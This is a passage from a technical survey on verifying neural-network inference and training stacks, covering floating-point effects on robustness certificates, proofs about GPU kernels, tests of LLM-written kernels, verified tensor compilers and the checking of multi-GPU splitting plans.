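and the input is x₁ = x₂ = 1. If each input can change by up to 0.15, the lead is smallest at x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 1.15, where it is 0.045. The label is therefore robust. Now round the weights to the nearest tenth:

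0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂.

At the original input the lead is 0.1, so the label is still correct and an accuracy test would not detect a problem. But at x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 1.15 the lead is −0.035 and the label changes. The old certificate still holds for the old weights but not for the new ones.

The operator can either verify the quantised network from scratch, treating its weights as the new constants, or prove how far quantisation moves the scores and check that the original certificate had enough margin. Coarser formats use up more of that margin. When Murray ran his unmodified image classifiers in float16, the false certificates he found had radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

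### How other people's requests change an answer

Batch size alone can change the order of additions. In the table of backdoored networks, Order1's accuracy with Flux on a CPU fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the batch grew from one image to ten. Order1 was designed to be that sensitive, and the same change moves an ordinary network's scores only slightly. In a language model, though, even a slight change can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores and so alter the rest of the answer.

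The cause lies in how a GPU shares out work. When few requests are waiting, a kernel may split each long sum among several cores, so that none of them stands idle, and then add the partial results. When many requests are waiting, it can give each sum to a single core. Take the four numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2. In 32-bit arithmetic:

- One core, adding from left to right, gets 0.
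- If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, they get 2²⁴ and −16,777,215, which sum to 1.

The same prompt can therefore get different answers on a busy server and a quiet one, even if the engine always picks the highest-scoring token. The user cannot see or control the other requests in the batch.

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests share the batch. Matrix products, normalisation and attention all need such kernels. Attention is the hardest to handle, because an engine may process a long prompt in one pass or several, and the order must not depend on that choice either. If every operation uses such kernels, the same request on the same hardware and software gives the same scores, bit for bit.

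This makes the kernel slower, because it can no longer divide the work in the fastest way for each batch size. Never splitting sums leaves cores idle when batches are small, and always splitting them adds unnecessary work when batches are large.

Batch-invariant kernels help verification because a verifier has to consider only one order for each environment. A different GPU or a new version of a kernel may use a different fixed order, and the kernels don't make the scores more accurate. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to need strong assumptions like a fixed order.

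### Where a formal definition meets GPU code

A verifier that knows the order of additions also needs a definition of the network that includes rounding. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, provides one inside the proof assistant Lean. The user defines a network once and can then interpret its numbers as exact reals, as intervals or as 32-bit floating-point numbers. TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic specifies every bit of each result. George and colleagues proved that, as long as results stay finite, this model's basic operations agree with the rule "compute exactly, then round".

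The bit-level model runs very slowly. In one experiment, a small search for inputs on which a neural controller might fail took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level model.

For speed, TorchLean can call GPU code written in CUDA, and Lean's knowledge stops there. For a batched matrix product, the Lean source contains a name, the types of the inputs and the type of the output. Lean can check that a program passes inputs of the right types, but it cannot examine what the GPU does with them. The system therefore relies on an assumption for each operation:

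GPU result ≈ result defined in Lean.

The assumption comes with conditions on array shapes, memory layout, rounding mode and the order of additions. Developers can test it, but nobody has proved it. TorchLean also includes theorems that FlashAttention's method of computing attention in blocks gives the same result as the standard formula. These theorems cover the method, but the correctness of the CUDA kernel that implements it is still an assumption.

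Even an untrusted GPU can help find a proof. On 30 MNIST problems, TorchLean's own methods proved 6 properties, while an external tool running on a GPU found bounds that would establish 13. TorchLean accepts such bounds only after Lean has checked them, so a faulty GPU cannot lead to a false theorem about the network's definition. A faulty GPU can still produce wrong outputs when it runs the network for users.

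### Verifying the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified part of a tool called VERAPAK. VERAPAK divides a region of inputs into boxes and runs another verifier on each one. If the result is "unknown", it divides the box again. If the dividing code lost a box, VERAPAK could declare a region safe without having examined all of it.

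Davis and colleagues modelled this code in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. They proved that the boxes fill the original region exactly, that they never overlap except at their edges, and that the process eventually stops. The model has about 400 lines, of which 100 are the algorithm and the rest mostly help the prover. Dafny checks it in about two minutes.

The proof assumes that the external verifiers are correct and that a sorting function from NumPy, a Python library, works as specified. It also uses real numbers, because floating-point reasoning was too demanding for the prover. VERAPAK itself is written in Python and uses floating point, so the researchers tested it on 100,000 random regions and found no violations, allowing for small rounding differences.

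Such differences are easy to produce. The published algorithm can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts of width 0.1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth part ends at 0.5 + 0.1, which gives 0.6, and the seventh starts at 6 × 0.1, which gives 0.6000000000000001. These two parts do not meet, so the theorem that the parts fill the interval exactly is false for the running code. This gap is harmless because no 64-bit number lies inside it, but the Dafny proof does not show that every such gap is harmless.

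One can also leave the verifier unproved and check its answers, as translation validation does for compilers. Davis and colleagues describe such a checker for Marabou, a widely used network verifier. Marabou produces a proof with its answer, and a verified program checks that proof. This protects users from bugs in Marabou's search. But a checker that assumes exact arithmetic could still accept the certificates for Murray's altered networks, because those certificates are correct in exact arithmetic.

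## Can GPU inference kernels be proved correct?

TorchLean assumes that each operation on the GPU gives approximately the result defined in Lean. Replacing that assumption with a theorem means proving that the inference kernel computes the right matrix product or attention step for every input, in whatever order its threads run. In 2026 several groups published proofs about GPU kernels, some for unmodified code from widely used libraries.

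### Thousands of threads, one memory

A programmer writes a kernel as code for one thread, and the GPU runs it in thousands of threads at once, each on its own part of the data. Threads advance in groups of 32, called warps, and one or more warps make up a block. The threads in a block can exchange data through a small, fast shared memory. Threads in different blocks share only the GPU's main memory, called global memory, and normally cannot synchronize with each other before the kernel finishes.

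A fast matrix multiplication kernel runs a loop in which threads copy a strip of each input matrix into shared memory and multiply the two strips. Before copying the next strips, the threads need a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread in the block wait for the others. Without it, one thread may overwrite a number that another has not yet read. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) gives an example of this mistake, one missing line in a kernel of about 300 lines of PTX. The faulty kernel can pass every test because, on a given GPU, the threads may always finish reading before any of them writes, even though PTX does not guarantee that order.

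Newer chips add more ways to make this mistake. With an asynchronous copy, a thread starts a transfer and continues with other work, so it must explicitly wait for the transfer to finish before using the data. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, the largest matrix instructions also run in the background. A group of threads issues them together, and a thread that reads its result registers too early may get an incomplete result.

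### Which value does a thread read?

On a GPU, one thread's writes can reach other threads late or out of order. A proof therefore cannot treat memory as a single list of values that each instruction updates in turn. It has to use the PTX memory model, a set of rules that determines which values a read may return. Koska and colleagues illustrate the rules with two threads in one block and a number x in global memory that starts at 0:

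```
thread 0:      x = 1      (write W)
both threads:  barrier
thread 1:      r = x      (read R)
```

Three links connect the write to the read:

1. Thread 0 performs W before it arrives at the barrier, because its instructions come in that order.
2. Thread 0's arrival comes before thread 1's return from the barrier, because a barrier guarantees this.
3. Thread 1 returns from the barrier before it performs R, again because of the order of its instructions.

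Together they form a causal chain from W to R. Under the model's causality axiom, R cannot return a value older than the one W stored. The initial 0 is older and nothing else writes to x, so r must be 1.

If the programmer leaves out the barrier, no chain connects the two threads and the model no longer guarantees that r is 1. The program then has a data race, meaning that two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines the order of the accesses. A particular GPU might still return 1 in every test.

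An asynchronous copy needs a longer chain, which must include an instruction that waits for the copy to finish. The copy's writes are not part of the instruction sequence of the thread that started it, so a barrier after the copy instruction guarantees nothing about the copied data without that wait. Some copies also reach memory by a separate route, which PTX calls a proxy. For these, the chain also needs a special fence, or a completion rule, that connects that route to the ordinary one.

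### Proving 454 instructions in Lean

The memory model determines whether a finished run was allowed, given a list of its reads and writes. It doesn't cover loops or branches, so Koska and colleagues had to add rules for them before they could prove anything about a program. In their Lean model, published in November 2026, each thread runs by itself and receives an arbitrary value whenever it reads memory. The memory model's rules then eliminate every combination of values that memory could not have supplied. In the example, thread 1 can't receive 7, because no write stored a 7, or 0, because that would break the causality axiom, so only the run with r = 1 remains.

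A theorem about a kernel then covers every launch that meets stated conditions, such as the input and output arrays not overlapping. The kernel must leave the right values in memory in every allowed run in which all threads finish. Koska and colleagues also construct one such run for each launch. If a mistake in the rules had ruled out every run, the theorem would have been vacuously true, like the CakeML theorem whose premise could never hold. Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, their model allows more outcomes, so it is more likely to block the proof of a correct kernel than to allow the proof of an incorrect one.

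They proved seven small examples:

| Example | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each number by a constant and add another | 18 | 1,077 |
| Matrix product, one thread per result | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix product with asynchronous copies and matrix instructions | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix product for Hopper, with copying and multiplying overlapped | 98 | 16,973 |
| FlashAttention, one thread per result | 67 | 2,045 |
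| Mixture of experts, as three kernels in a row | 120 | 5,722 |
| Two blocks that take jobs from a shared counter | 15 | 876 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 |

The proofs average 75 lines per instruction, but the Hopper matrix product needed 173 and FlashAttention only 31, even though FlashAttention has the harder mathematics. The threads hardly interact in this simple version of FlashAttention, whereas the Hopper kernel keeps copies, barriers and matrix instructions in progress at the same time. Synchronisation therefore seems to account for most of the proof effort, and the FlashAttention kernels that services run use a lot of it.

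The model is general enough to handle the last example, unlike checkers that need to know each thread's path in advance. Each block adds 1 to a counter with an atomic instruction, one that no other thread can interrupt, and receives the counter's old value. The block that gets 0 sets x to 1, and the block that gets 1 sets y to 2. Nobody can predict which block will set which variable, but the proof shows that x always ends as 1, y as 2 and the counter as 2.

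Koska and colleagues wrote all the PTX by hand to keep it simple, and their model covers 81 instruction forms. Compilers usually produce less readable code, with rearranged arithmetic. The model also treats every floating-point number as an exact real number, so a kernel that kept its running total in 16 bits and lost most of its accuracy could still satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore rules out a wrong formula but gives no value for τ in the error budget.

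The theorems also don't show that a kernel ever finishes. They assume that ptxas and the chip work correctly, and that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, such as reading a number from a misaligned address. That last assumption is hard to prove. Suppose x and y both start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, makes a misaligned access if the value is 1, and then sets y to 1. Thread 1 copies y into x. If each thread runs its instructions in order, the program is safe, because x can become 1 only after thread 0 has read it. But ptxas may move the write to y ahead of the read of x. Thread 1 can then copy the 1 into x before thread 0 reads it, causing thread 0 to make the misaligned access.

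### Checking production code with TensorLean

TensorLean, a system that researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK released in the same month, starts from production source code. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, lists four properties that it proves about a kernel:

- It has no data races.
- It always finishes.
- Its output is correct to within a stated tolerance.
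- It leaves all other memory untouched.

These come close to what the kernel layer owes in a full-stack argument, and they include two things that the proofs by Koska and colleagues lack, termination and a bound on rounding. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take the library's source code without changing it.
2. Write a specification in Lean, in terms of whole arrays, with operators named as in PyTorch.
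3. Compile the source to PTX and load a formal definition of PTX.
4. Build a graph of which operations must happen before which others, and use it to prove that the kernel has no races and terminates.
5. Run the PTX on symbols instead of numbers to find the final contents of memory.
6. Translate the specification from arrays into bytes in GPU memory.
7. Prove that the two agree, using Lean's own checker and two automatic solvers, Z3 and cvc5.

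Verification is much easier if the kernel is first proved free of races. If no two threads conflict, every order of execution leaves the same values in memory, so one symbolic run covers them all. For many loops, including the central loop in FlashAttention, TensorLean derives a formula for the state after any number of iterations, and a single solver query is then enough to check the loop.

It first proves that the kernel's result equals the specified one in exact arithmetic, then bounds the rounding error separately. This way, a small mistake in a formula cannot pass just because its effect is within the tolerance.

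The developers checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention 2, 3 and 4 and in DeepGEMM, a library of matrix products. They proved 83 correct. The other 66 led them to 38 bugs, all of which they reported to the projects concerned: 23 in FlashAttention, 7 in Liger Kernel, 3 in TileOPs, 2 each in TileLang and DeepGEMM, and 1 in Triton. A bug can belong to more than one of these types:

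| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Memory access error | 19 |
| Numerical bug | 13 |
| Data race | 7 |
| Read of uninitialised memory | 5 |
| Undefined behaviour | 5 |
| Error in the algorithm | 3 |
| Miscompilation | 2 |
| Deadlock (threads waiting for each other forever) | 1 |

Most of the unproved instances were not failures of the method. Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, 56 passed, and the other 46 each failed because of a bug in the source. The counts don't show how many of the bugs affect the settings that AI services normally use.

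One of the races, in FlashAttention 4, never appeared in 17,760 test runs. Current chips may never trigger it, but the tests can't rule out a rare failure. A fault with a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in each run would go undetected in that many independent runs about 41% of the time, and a busy server can launch a kernel millions of times a day.

TensorLean's specifications total 10,278 lines for 151,285 lines of kernel source, or about one line for every 15. seL4 needed 27 lines of proof for each line of C, but the two ratios measure different things, because TensorLean's solvers find most of the proof, while seL4's developers wrote theirs by hand. The solvers are part of the trusted base unless Lean rechecks their answers. The proofs are about PTX, so they don't cover ptxas or the chip.

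### Comparing a kernel with a trusted version

Engineers rewrite the same few dozen operations for every new chip, number format and serving engine, so there is usually already a trusted kernel to compare a new one against. An equivalence checker can prove that the two compute the same function, so nobody has to write a separate specification. Volta was the first such checker for GPU kernels. For a well-defined class of kernels, it can always determine whether two are equivalent, but each thread's path through the program and the memory addresses it uses must be known in advance.

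*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) presents a checker aimed at finding bugs. The checker runs the two kernels being compared on symbols, so that each output becomes a formula, and then subtracts one formula from the other. If the difference simplifies to zero, the outputs agree for all inputs.

One of their examples is an old bug in vLLM. To encode the position of a token, many models rotate pairs of numbers, and for one family of models vLLM paired the wrong ones. With c and s as the cosine and sine of the angle, the first outputs were

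shipped kernel: cx₀ − sx₂

reference: cx₀ − sx₁

The difference is s(x₁ − x₂). Racer looks for values that make it non-zero, such as s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and reports them as a counterexample.

Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and maintainers or independent contributors have so far confirmed 41. Racer detected 35 of the 82 bugs as races or memory errors during the symbolic run, and another 41 showed up as differing outputs. Vu and Tan found the last 6 by reading code for which Racer had returned no verdict.

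Developers normally test a kernel by running it and a reference on random numbers. Vu and Tan sort 30 of the bugs by why such tests miss them:

- **Rare inputs (7 bugs).** One function should replace every number between −0.5 and 0.5 with 0, including the end points, but the kernel kept the end points. Random inputs almost never equal 0.5 exactly.
- **Hidden inputs (11).** A kernel added its partial sums to a memory cell that nobody had set to zero. The result was right whenever the cell happened to contain zero already.
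- **Unchecked outputs (6).** A kernel with 64 results to store wrote 4,096 values. The first 64 were correct, and the other 4,032 overwrote whatever came next in memory.
- **Errors below the tolerance (6).** A kernel had to recover a variance v from a stored value equal to 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. It added ε where it should have subtracted it, so every variance came out too large by 2ε.

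The remaining 52 had other causes, such as tests that never reached the faulty code or that shared its mistake.

Vu and Tan judged that even testing every possible input, in a configuration that triggers the bug, would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. NVIDIA's checking tool, compute-sanitizer, detected 18, and Volta detected 9. Racer was bound to come first because the list consists of bugs found with it, and nobody knows how many bugs the other tools would find that Racer misses.

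Each check covers all input values but only one launch configuration, with fixed array sizes. Because Racer assumes exact arithmetic, it also treats every order in which threads atomically add to the same total as equivalent. In deployed models, that order can change from run to run, and floating-point rounding can then change the result.

### Proofs for kernels that language models write

Language models now write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them. Some researchers therefore have the models also write correctness proofs, which a proof assistant checks.

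In LARK, the reference is a PyTorch program. Zhang and colleagues defined the GPU and each of its operations in Lean in advance, so people have to review those definitions only once. LARK first requires a proof that the kernel has no races. That proof fails for the matrix product without its barrier, and the failure shows which two threads use the same cell of shared memory. A language model then splits the kernel into segments and proves that the split is faithful and that each segment matches its part of the PyTorch program.

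On KernelCraft, a set of kernel-writing tasks, the model GLM 5.3 produced fully proved kernels for 10 of 12 basic tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all 5 harder ones. Zhang and colleagues also applied LARK to ten randomly chosen production kernels from open-source serving software, verifying nine and finding a new data race in the tenth.

LARK's model gives the GPU unlimited memory, so a write beyond the end of an array doesn't affect the theorem. The kernel that stored 4,096 values instead of 64 could therefore count as correct. This omission is serious on a server that keeps several people's data in the same memory. Memory access errors were also the most common type of error that TensorLean found.

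LARK uses exact arithmetic too. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, work with 32-bit floating-point numbers instead. The difference can decide whether a rewriting is valid. For real numbers,

eˣ / (1 + eˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 100, the exponential on the left overflows to infinity, so the left-hand side becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is "not a number". The right-hand side gives 1. A checker that uses real numbers would accept a kernel that replaced one formula with the other.

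In Browne and colleagues' system, a fixed program translates both the PyTorch code and the CUDA code into Lean, so nobody has to trust a language model's translation. The Lean version of the kernel runs one thread after another, which is valid only if the threads do not interfere with each other. A separate tool, VerCors, has to prove that they don't. Both translations represent the exponential as the same unspecified function. The theorem therefore holds whatever that function is, as long as PyTorch and the kernel use the same one, which they may not if the PyTorch reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU.

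Browne and colleagues tried the system on 30 problems from KernelBench, a common benchmark for kernel-writing models. They chose the problems from those their translators could handle. Requiring equality in 32-bit arithmetic rules out the many fast kernels that add numbers in a different order from the reference.

| System | Code it checks | What it compares the code with | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
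| Koska and colleagues | Hand-written PTX | Lean specification | Exact |
| TensorLean | PTX compiled from production source | Lean specification | Exact, plus a bound on rounding |
| Racer | PTX, usually compiled from production source | Another kernel | Exact |
| LARK | PTX, CUDA or AMD's HIP | PyTorch program | Exact |
| Browne and colleagues | A limited part of CUDA | PyTorch program | 32-bit floating point |

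### Proving only that a kernel is safe

Proving that a kernel is safe is easier than proving that it computes the right function. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) used language models to annotate generated kernels for VerCors, and proved safety for 74% of the kernels for KernelBench's basic problems. It could prove that a kernel computes the right function only for operations that treat each array element separately.

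Another approach is to write kernels in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The compiler checks a GPU kernel as if a single thread ran it, so it cannot detect conflicts between threads. In *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, Pasham (2026) describes an early preview of an addition to cuda-oxide, a system for writing kernels in Rust. The addition uses Lean to prove that no thread reads or writes outside an array, no two threads race, and every thread in a block reaches each barrier. The finished kernel then needs no checks while it runs. Pasham notes that a kernel that subtracts instead of adding would still pass, and expects users to find gaps in the preview's guarantees.

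NVIDIA's cuTile Rust divides each output array into separate pieces, so no two threads can write to the same piece. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* reports a proof that programs written in the safe part of cuTile Rust have no data races. These programs still check array bounds at run time, except where the compiler can show that a check is redundant.

Such proofs correspond roughly to SPARK's "Silver" level. They would support the claim that one user's request cannot overwrite another's data, but they would not show that a model's answers are right.

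### How often tests accept wrong kernels

Most kernels that language models write have no proof of correctness. The usual test runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed shape and compares the results with PyTorch's. KernelBench, for instance, draws five inputs, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026).

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 machine-written kernels that had passed the checks of a public collection of training examples. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so they counted a kernel as having passed if the collection recorded a speed-up for it. To avoid disputes over tolerances, they used several checks that don't need one, such as whether five runs on the same input give identical bytes. Of the kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed at least one of these checks.

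That figure depends heavily on one check, in which the input contains infinities and "not a number" values. The PyTorch version passes these values on to its output, but 868 of the kernels failed to reproduce them correctly, often returning ordinary numbers instead. Without this check, the failure rate falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that the check is fair because each kernel is meant to replace a PyTorch operation exactly. The check matters most in training, where engineers use such values to detect that a calculation has gone wrong. A proof that treats floats as real numbers would also miss this defect, because the real numbers include neither infinities nor "not a number" values.

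If checks that involve a tolerance also count, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one fault, or 42.9% excluding the check on infinities. These kernels were training examples for kernel-writing models, so the rates are weak evidence about kernels that engineers have reviewed and deployed.

A test with too loose a tolerance can pass an incorrect kernel. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a test of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, on rows of 393,216 numbers. Each correct output is about 0.0000025, but the test allowed an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. One kernel that did pass produced rows of probabilities that summed to 384 instead of 1.

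Other faults appear only when a kernel is run repeatedly or on inputs the tests did not cover. *KernelAudit* (2026) includes a kernel that was accurate on its first call and wrong in 75% of its outputs on the second and third. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) examined the top five entries in each of four rounds of a public competition for fast linear-algebra kernels. All 20 had passed the scored tests, but 18 failed on further inputs.

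Better tests would catch many of these faults without any proof. *The Correctness Illusion* tested 24 purpose-built kernels on varied shapes and inputs, comparing the results with a 64-bit reference. The tests caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

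## Can the compilers between a model and the GPU be verified?

Proofs about inference kernels mostly stop at PTX. They don't show that the kernels together compute the model as written, because a graph compiler chooses the kernels and generates many of them. They also don't cover the machine code that ptxas produces. CompCert's theorem covers most of the equivalent steps for C programs. Researchers have verified parts of the earlier compilation steps for AI models since at least 2022, but ptxas remains closed-source and unverified.

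### From graph to machine code

The usual route for a large model on NVIDIA hardware has six steps:

1. A framework such as PyTorch records the model as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes.
2. The graph compiler replaces parts of the graph with cheaper equivalents.
3. If the model is too big for one GPU, another tool splits the operations and data among several and adds the communication between them.
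4. The compiler fuses neighbouring operations, so that one kernel does the work of several. It then writes each kernel as loops over array elements and decides where in memory the results go.
5. A code generator turns the loops into PTX. Vu and Tan note that CUDA C++, Triton and several other kernel languages all pass through PTX.
6. ptxas turns the PTX into machine code, known as SASS. The finished file is called a cubin.

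Fusing operations into one kernel is a correct optimisation over the real numbers, but it can change the result in floating point. Suppose one operation adds a bias of 1 to 256, and the next subtracts 256. If each operation has its own kernel, the first must store its result in memory, perhaps in bfloat16. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 257 rounds to 256 and the final answer is 0. A fused kernel can keep the intermediate result in a 32-bit register, and its answer is 1.

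### What "preserving meaning" can mean for a model

CompCert's definition rules out this fusion because it requires the compiled program to round wherever the source does. A graph compiler that followed this rule would lose many of its best optimisations. The fused answer is also better here, because the ideal network's answer is 1.

Whether a compiler's output counts as correct can depend on what it is compared with, as a bug in PyTorch's torch.compile shows. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives a short program that computes a softmax, adds up the probabilities and rounds the total down to a whole number. In exact arithmetic, the probabilities sum to 1. The compiler replaces the sum with 1.0, so the compiled program always returns 1. Without compilation, rounding errors can leave the sum at 0.99999994, and the program then returns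 0. The compiled program gives the same result as the ideal network, but the paper counts it as wrong because it differs from the program that the developer wrote and tested.

Setting an error tolerance for each rewrite wouldn't be enough either. The replacement changes the sum by only 0.00000006, but the next operation turns that into a difference of 1.

A specification for a graph compiler therefore has to define which differences are acceptable. It could require identical bits, a bounded error in the final scores, or, as Icing does, one of a listed set of results. Most of the published proofs use a simpler standard, equality over the real numbers. This rules out wrong formulas, misplaced data and missing terms, but leaves rounding to a separate error analysis, which would have to supply the graph compiler's share of the error budget.

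### A verified compiler for tensor programs

*A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to CompCert's approach. Its source language, ATL, describes tensors by formulas for their elements. A programmer first optimises an ATL program by applying rewrite rules, each proved in Rocq to leave the result unchanged. One rule splits a loop into tiles that fit in fast memory. The compiler then turns the program into loops that write to memory.

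That last translation is awkward to prove because the loops may store elements in a different order from the tensor's own. The compiler keeps track of this with a function θ, which gives the memory position of each element. In simplified form, the theorem is:

if the program e evaluates to the tensor t, then running the compiled code adds each element t[i] to the memory cell θ(i) and changes nothing else.

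The theorem applies only if the output array already exists and is large enough, the inputs in memory match those in the ATL program, and θ never maps two elements to the same cell.

Attempting the proof exposed a bug in the compiler that the team had published earlier. ATL has an operation that drops the first k elements of a tensor. With ten elements and k = 3, the compiler produced code like this:

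```
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
    o[i - 3] = e(i);
```

The first three passes write to memory before the start of `o`. The rewrite rules had only produced safe uses of the operation, but the language also let programmers write unsafe ones. The team added a type system that tracks padding and rejects unsafe programs. The theorem covers every program the type system accepts, so nobody has to repeat the proof for each one. On the programs tested, the compiled code ran about as fast as code from Halide, an established compiler for image processing and other array programs.

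The theorem does not cover GPU code, because its target is a small, sequential part of C and it treats floating-point numbers as reals. In *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization*, Liu (2026) suggests removing the second limitation in future work. Compiling the C code with CompCert would not yet give one theorem for the whole path, because CompCert's definition of C rounds after every operation and ATL's never rounds.

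Liu's thesis also formalises CuTe layouts, the notation that NVIDIA's CUTLASS library uses to describe where tensor elements lie in memory. For a matrix with two rows and three columns, the layout with strides (3, 1) puts element (i, j) at position 3i + j, which stores the matrix row by row. Strides of (1, 2) put it at i + 2j, which stores the matrix column by column. Fast kernels combine many such layouts, and Liu proved rules for combining them. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends ATL to sparse tensors, whose storage formats can leave out the zeros.

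*TorchProbe* (2023) raises a practical objection to verified compilers for deep learning. The languages and compilers change quickly, and every change can require new proofs from people with rare skills. Translation validation avoids some of that work. *TorchProbe* cites a tool by Bang and colleagues that uses an automatic solver to compare a tensor program with the output of MLIR, a widely used compiler framework. Verifying only the compiler's rewrite rules also reduces the work.

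### Proving rewrite rules for tensors of every size

XLA is a graph compiler that JAX, TensorFlow and PyTorch can use. It always runs an "algebraic simplifier", which contains hundreds of rewrite rules that developers have tested but not proved correct. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves such rules automatically for tensors with any number of axes, each of any length.

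A proof for one number of axes isn't enough, as an example by Arora and colleagues shows. The left side of their rule keeps the first half of every axis, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set an element to zero if its position, counting from 0, is at least 1 on every axis. For the list (a, b, c, d), they give the same result:

left: (a, b) → (a, 0)

right: (a, c) → (a, 0)

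The rule is true for lists but false for tables. In a table with two axes, the first row and first column remain. The left side's first row then contains the table's first and second entries, while the right side's contains the first and third.

Nobody can check every number of axes separately. Arora and colleagues proved that each rule has a number k such that any counterexample with more than k axes can be cut down to one with k. If the rule reads n different positions in a tensor and tests m conditions, then a large enough k is

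n(n − 1)/2 + m.

For instance, a rule about padding reads one position and tests two conditions, so k is 2 and the tool checks only the cases with one axis and two axes. When a rule treats several groups of axes differently, each group has its own k, and the tool checks all the combinations. The solver treats the length of every axis as an arbitrary whole number, so each check covers all sizes.

The researchers tried the tool on all 175 rules in the simplifier:

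| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 |
| Sums, matrix products and convolutions | 22 | 17 |
| Reshaping and other changes that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 |
| Others | 58 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 115 |

TensorRight proved 108 of the 115 rules in under a second each, and the slowest took 23.33 seconds. Developers can therefore rerun it whenever they edit a rule. Rules involving sums aren't fully automatic, because most of them needed a hint about which terms on the two sides correspond, and a few needed a person to finish part of the proof.

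A quick checker could also make the compiler better. One XLA rule merges the padding around an image into the convolution that follows, but only in easy cases. XLA's developers wrote of the harder cases in a source code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues wrote a general version of the rule and used TensorRight to prove it correct.

The proofs cover rules that the researchers rewrote in TensorRight's own language, so a mistake in XLA's C++ code could still go unnoticed. The proofs also treat tensor elements as real numbers, integers or Booleans, so a rule that regroups a long sum passes even though regrouping can change the result in floating point.

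### Models split over many GPUs

Splitting a model across GPUs introduces errors that no proof about a single GPU can catch. Suppose a model multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the products. One GPU computes 2 × 4 = 8 and another computes 3 × 5 = 15. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial results and gives both GPUs the total, 23. If the software leaves out the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 8 and the other with 15, and neither reports an error.

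*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing the split model with an unsplit one works badly for finding such mistakes in training. Splitting changes the order of additions, so the results differ slightly even when everything is correct. No single GPU can run the largest models for comparison, and a smaller test may miss errors that occur only at full scale.

TrainVerify instead compares the original graph f with the split graph g and proves that

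for every input x, g(x) = f(x).

The graphs cover a complete training step, including the backward pass that computes how to change the weights. Because the proof uses real numbers, rounding noise can't hide a missing term. Two techniques make the problem small enough for Z3:

- **Shrinking the tensors.** Every element of a matrix product follows the same formula, so checking a tiny matrix is enough. The tiny version must still contain at least one addition, which means that the dimension summed over can't shrink to 1. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the reduced tensors extends to the full ones.
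- **Cutting the model into stages.** If each stage of g matches the corresponding stage of f, the whole models match. Z3 can then work on many stages in parallel.

The researchers checked six plans for splitting well-known models:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
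| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

A two-day check is tolerable before a training run that lasts weeks, though each new plan needs its own check. TrainVerify also detected all 14 real bugs that the team reproduced from three training frameworks, each within a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it works with. In one of these, an example program divided a text among several GPUs without dividing the table of position codes, so each GPU processed its piece as if it were the beginning of the text.

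TrainVerify's proof assumes that the kernels and communication libraries do what the graph prescribes, and it does not cover errors in managing memory buffers. It can also leave out deliberate approximations. For example, some training runs reduce communication by sending each token only to experts on a limited set of machines. If the user allows it, TrainVerify replaces this restricted routing with the unrestricted version before comparing the graphs, so the theorem does not describe exactly the calculation that runs.

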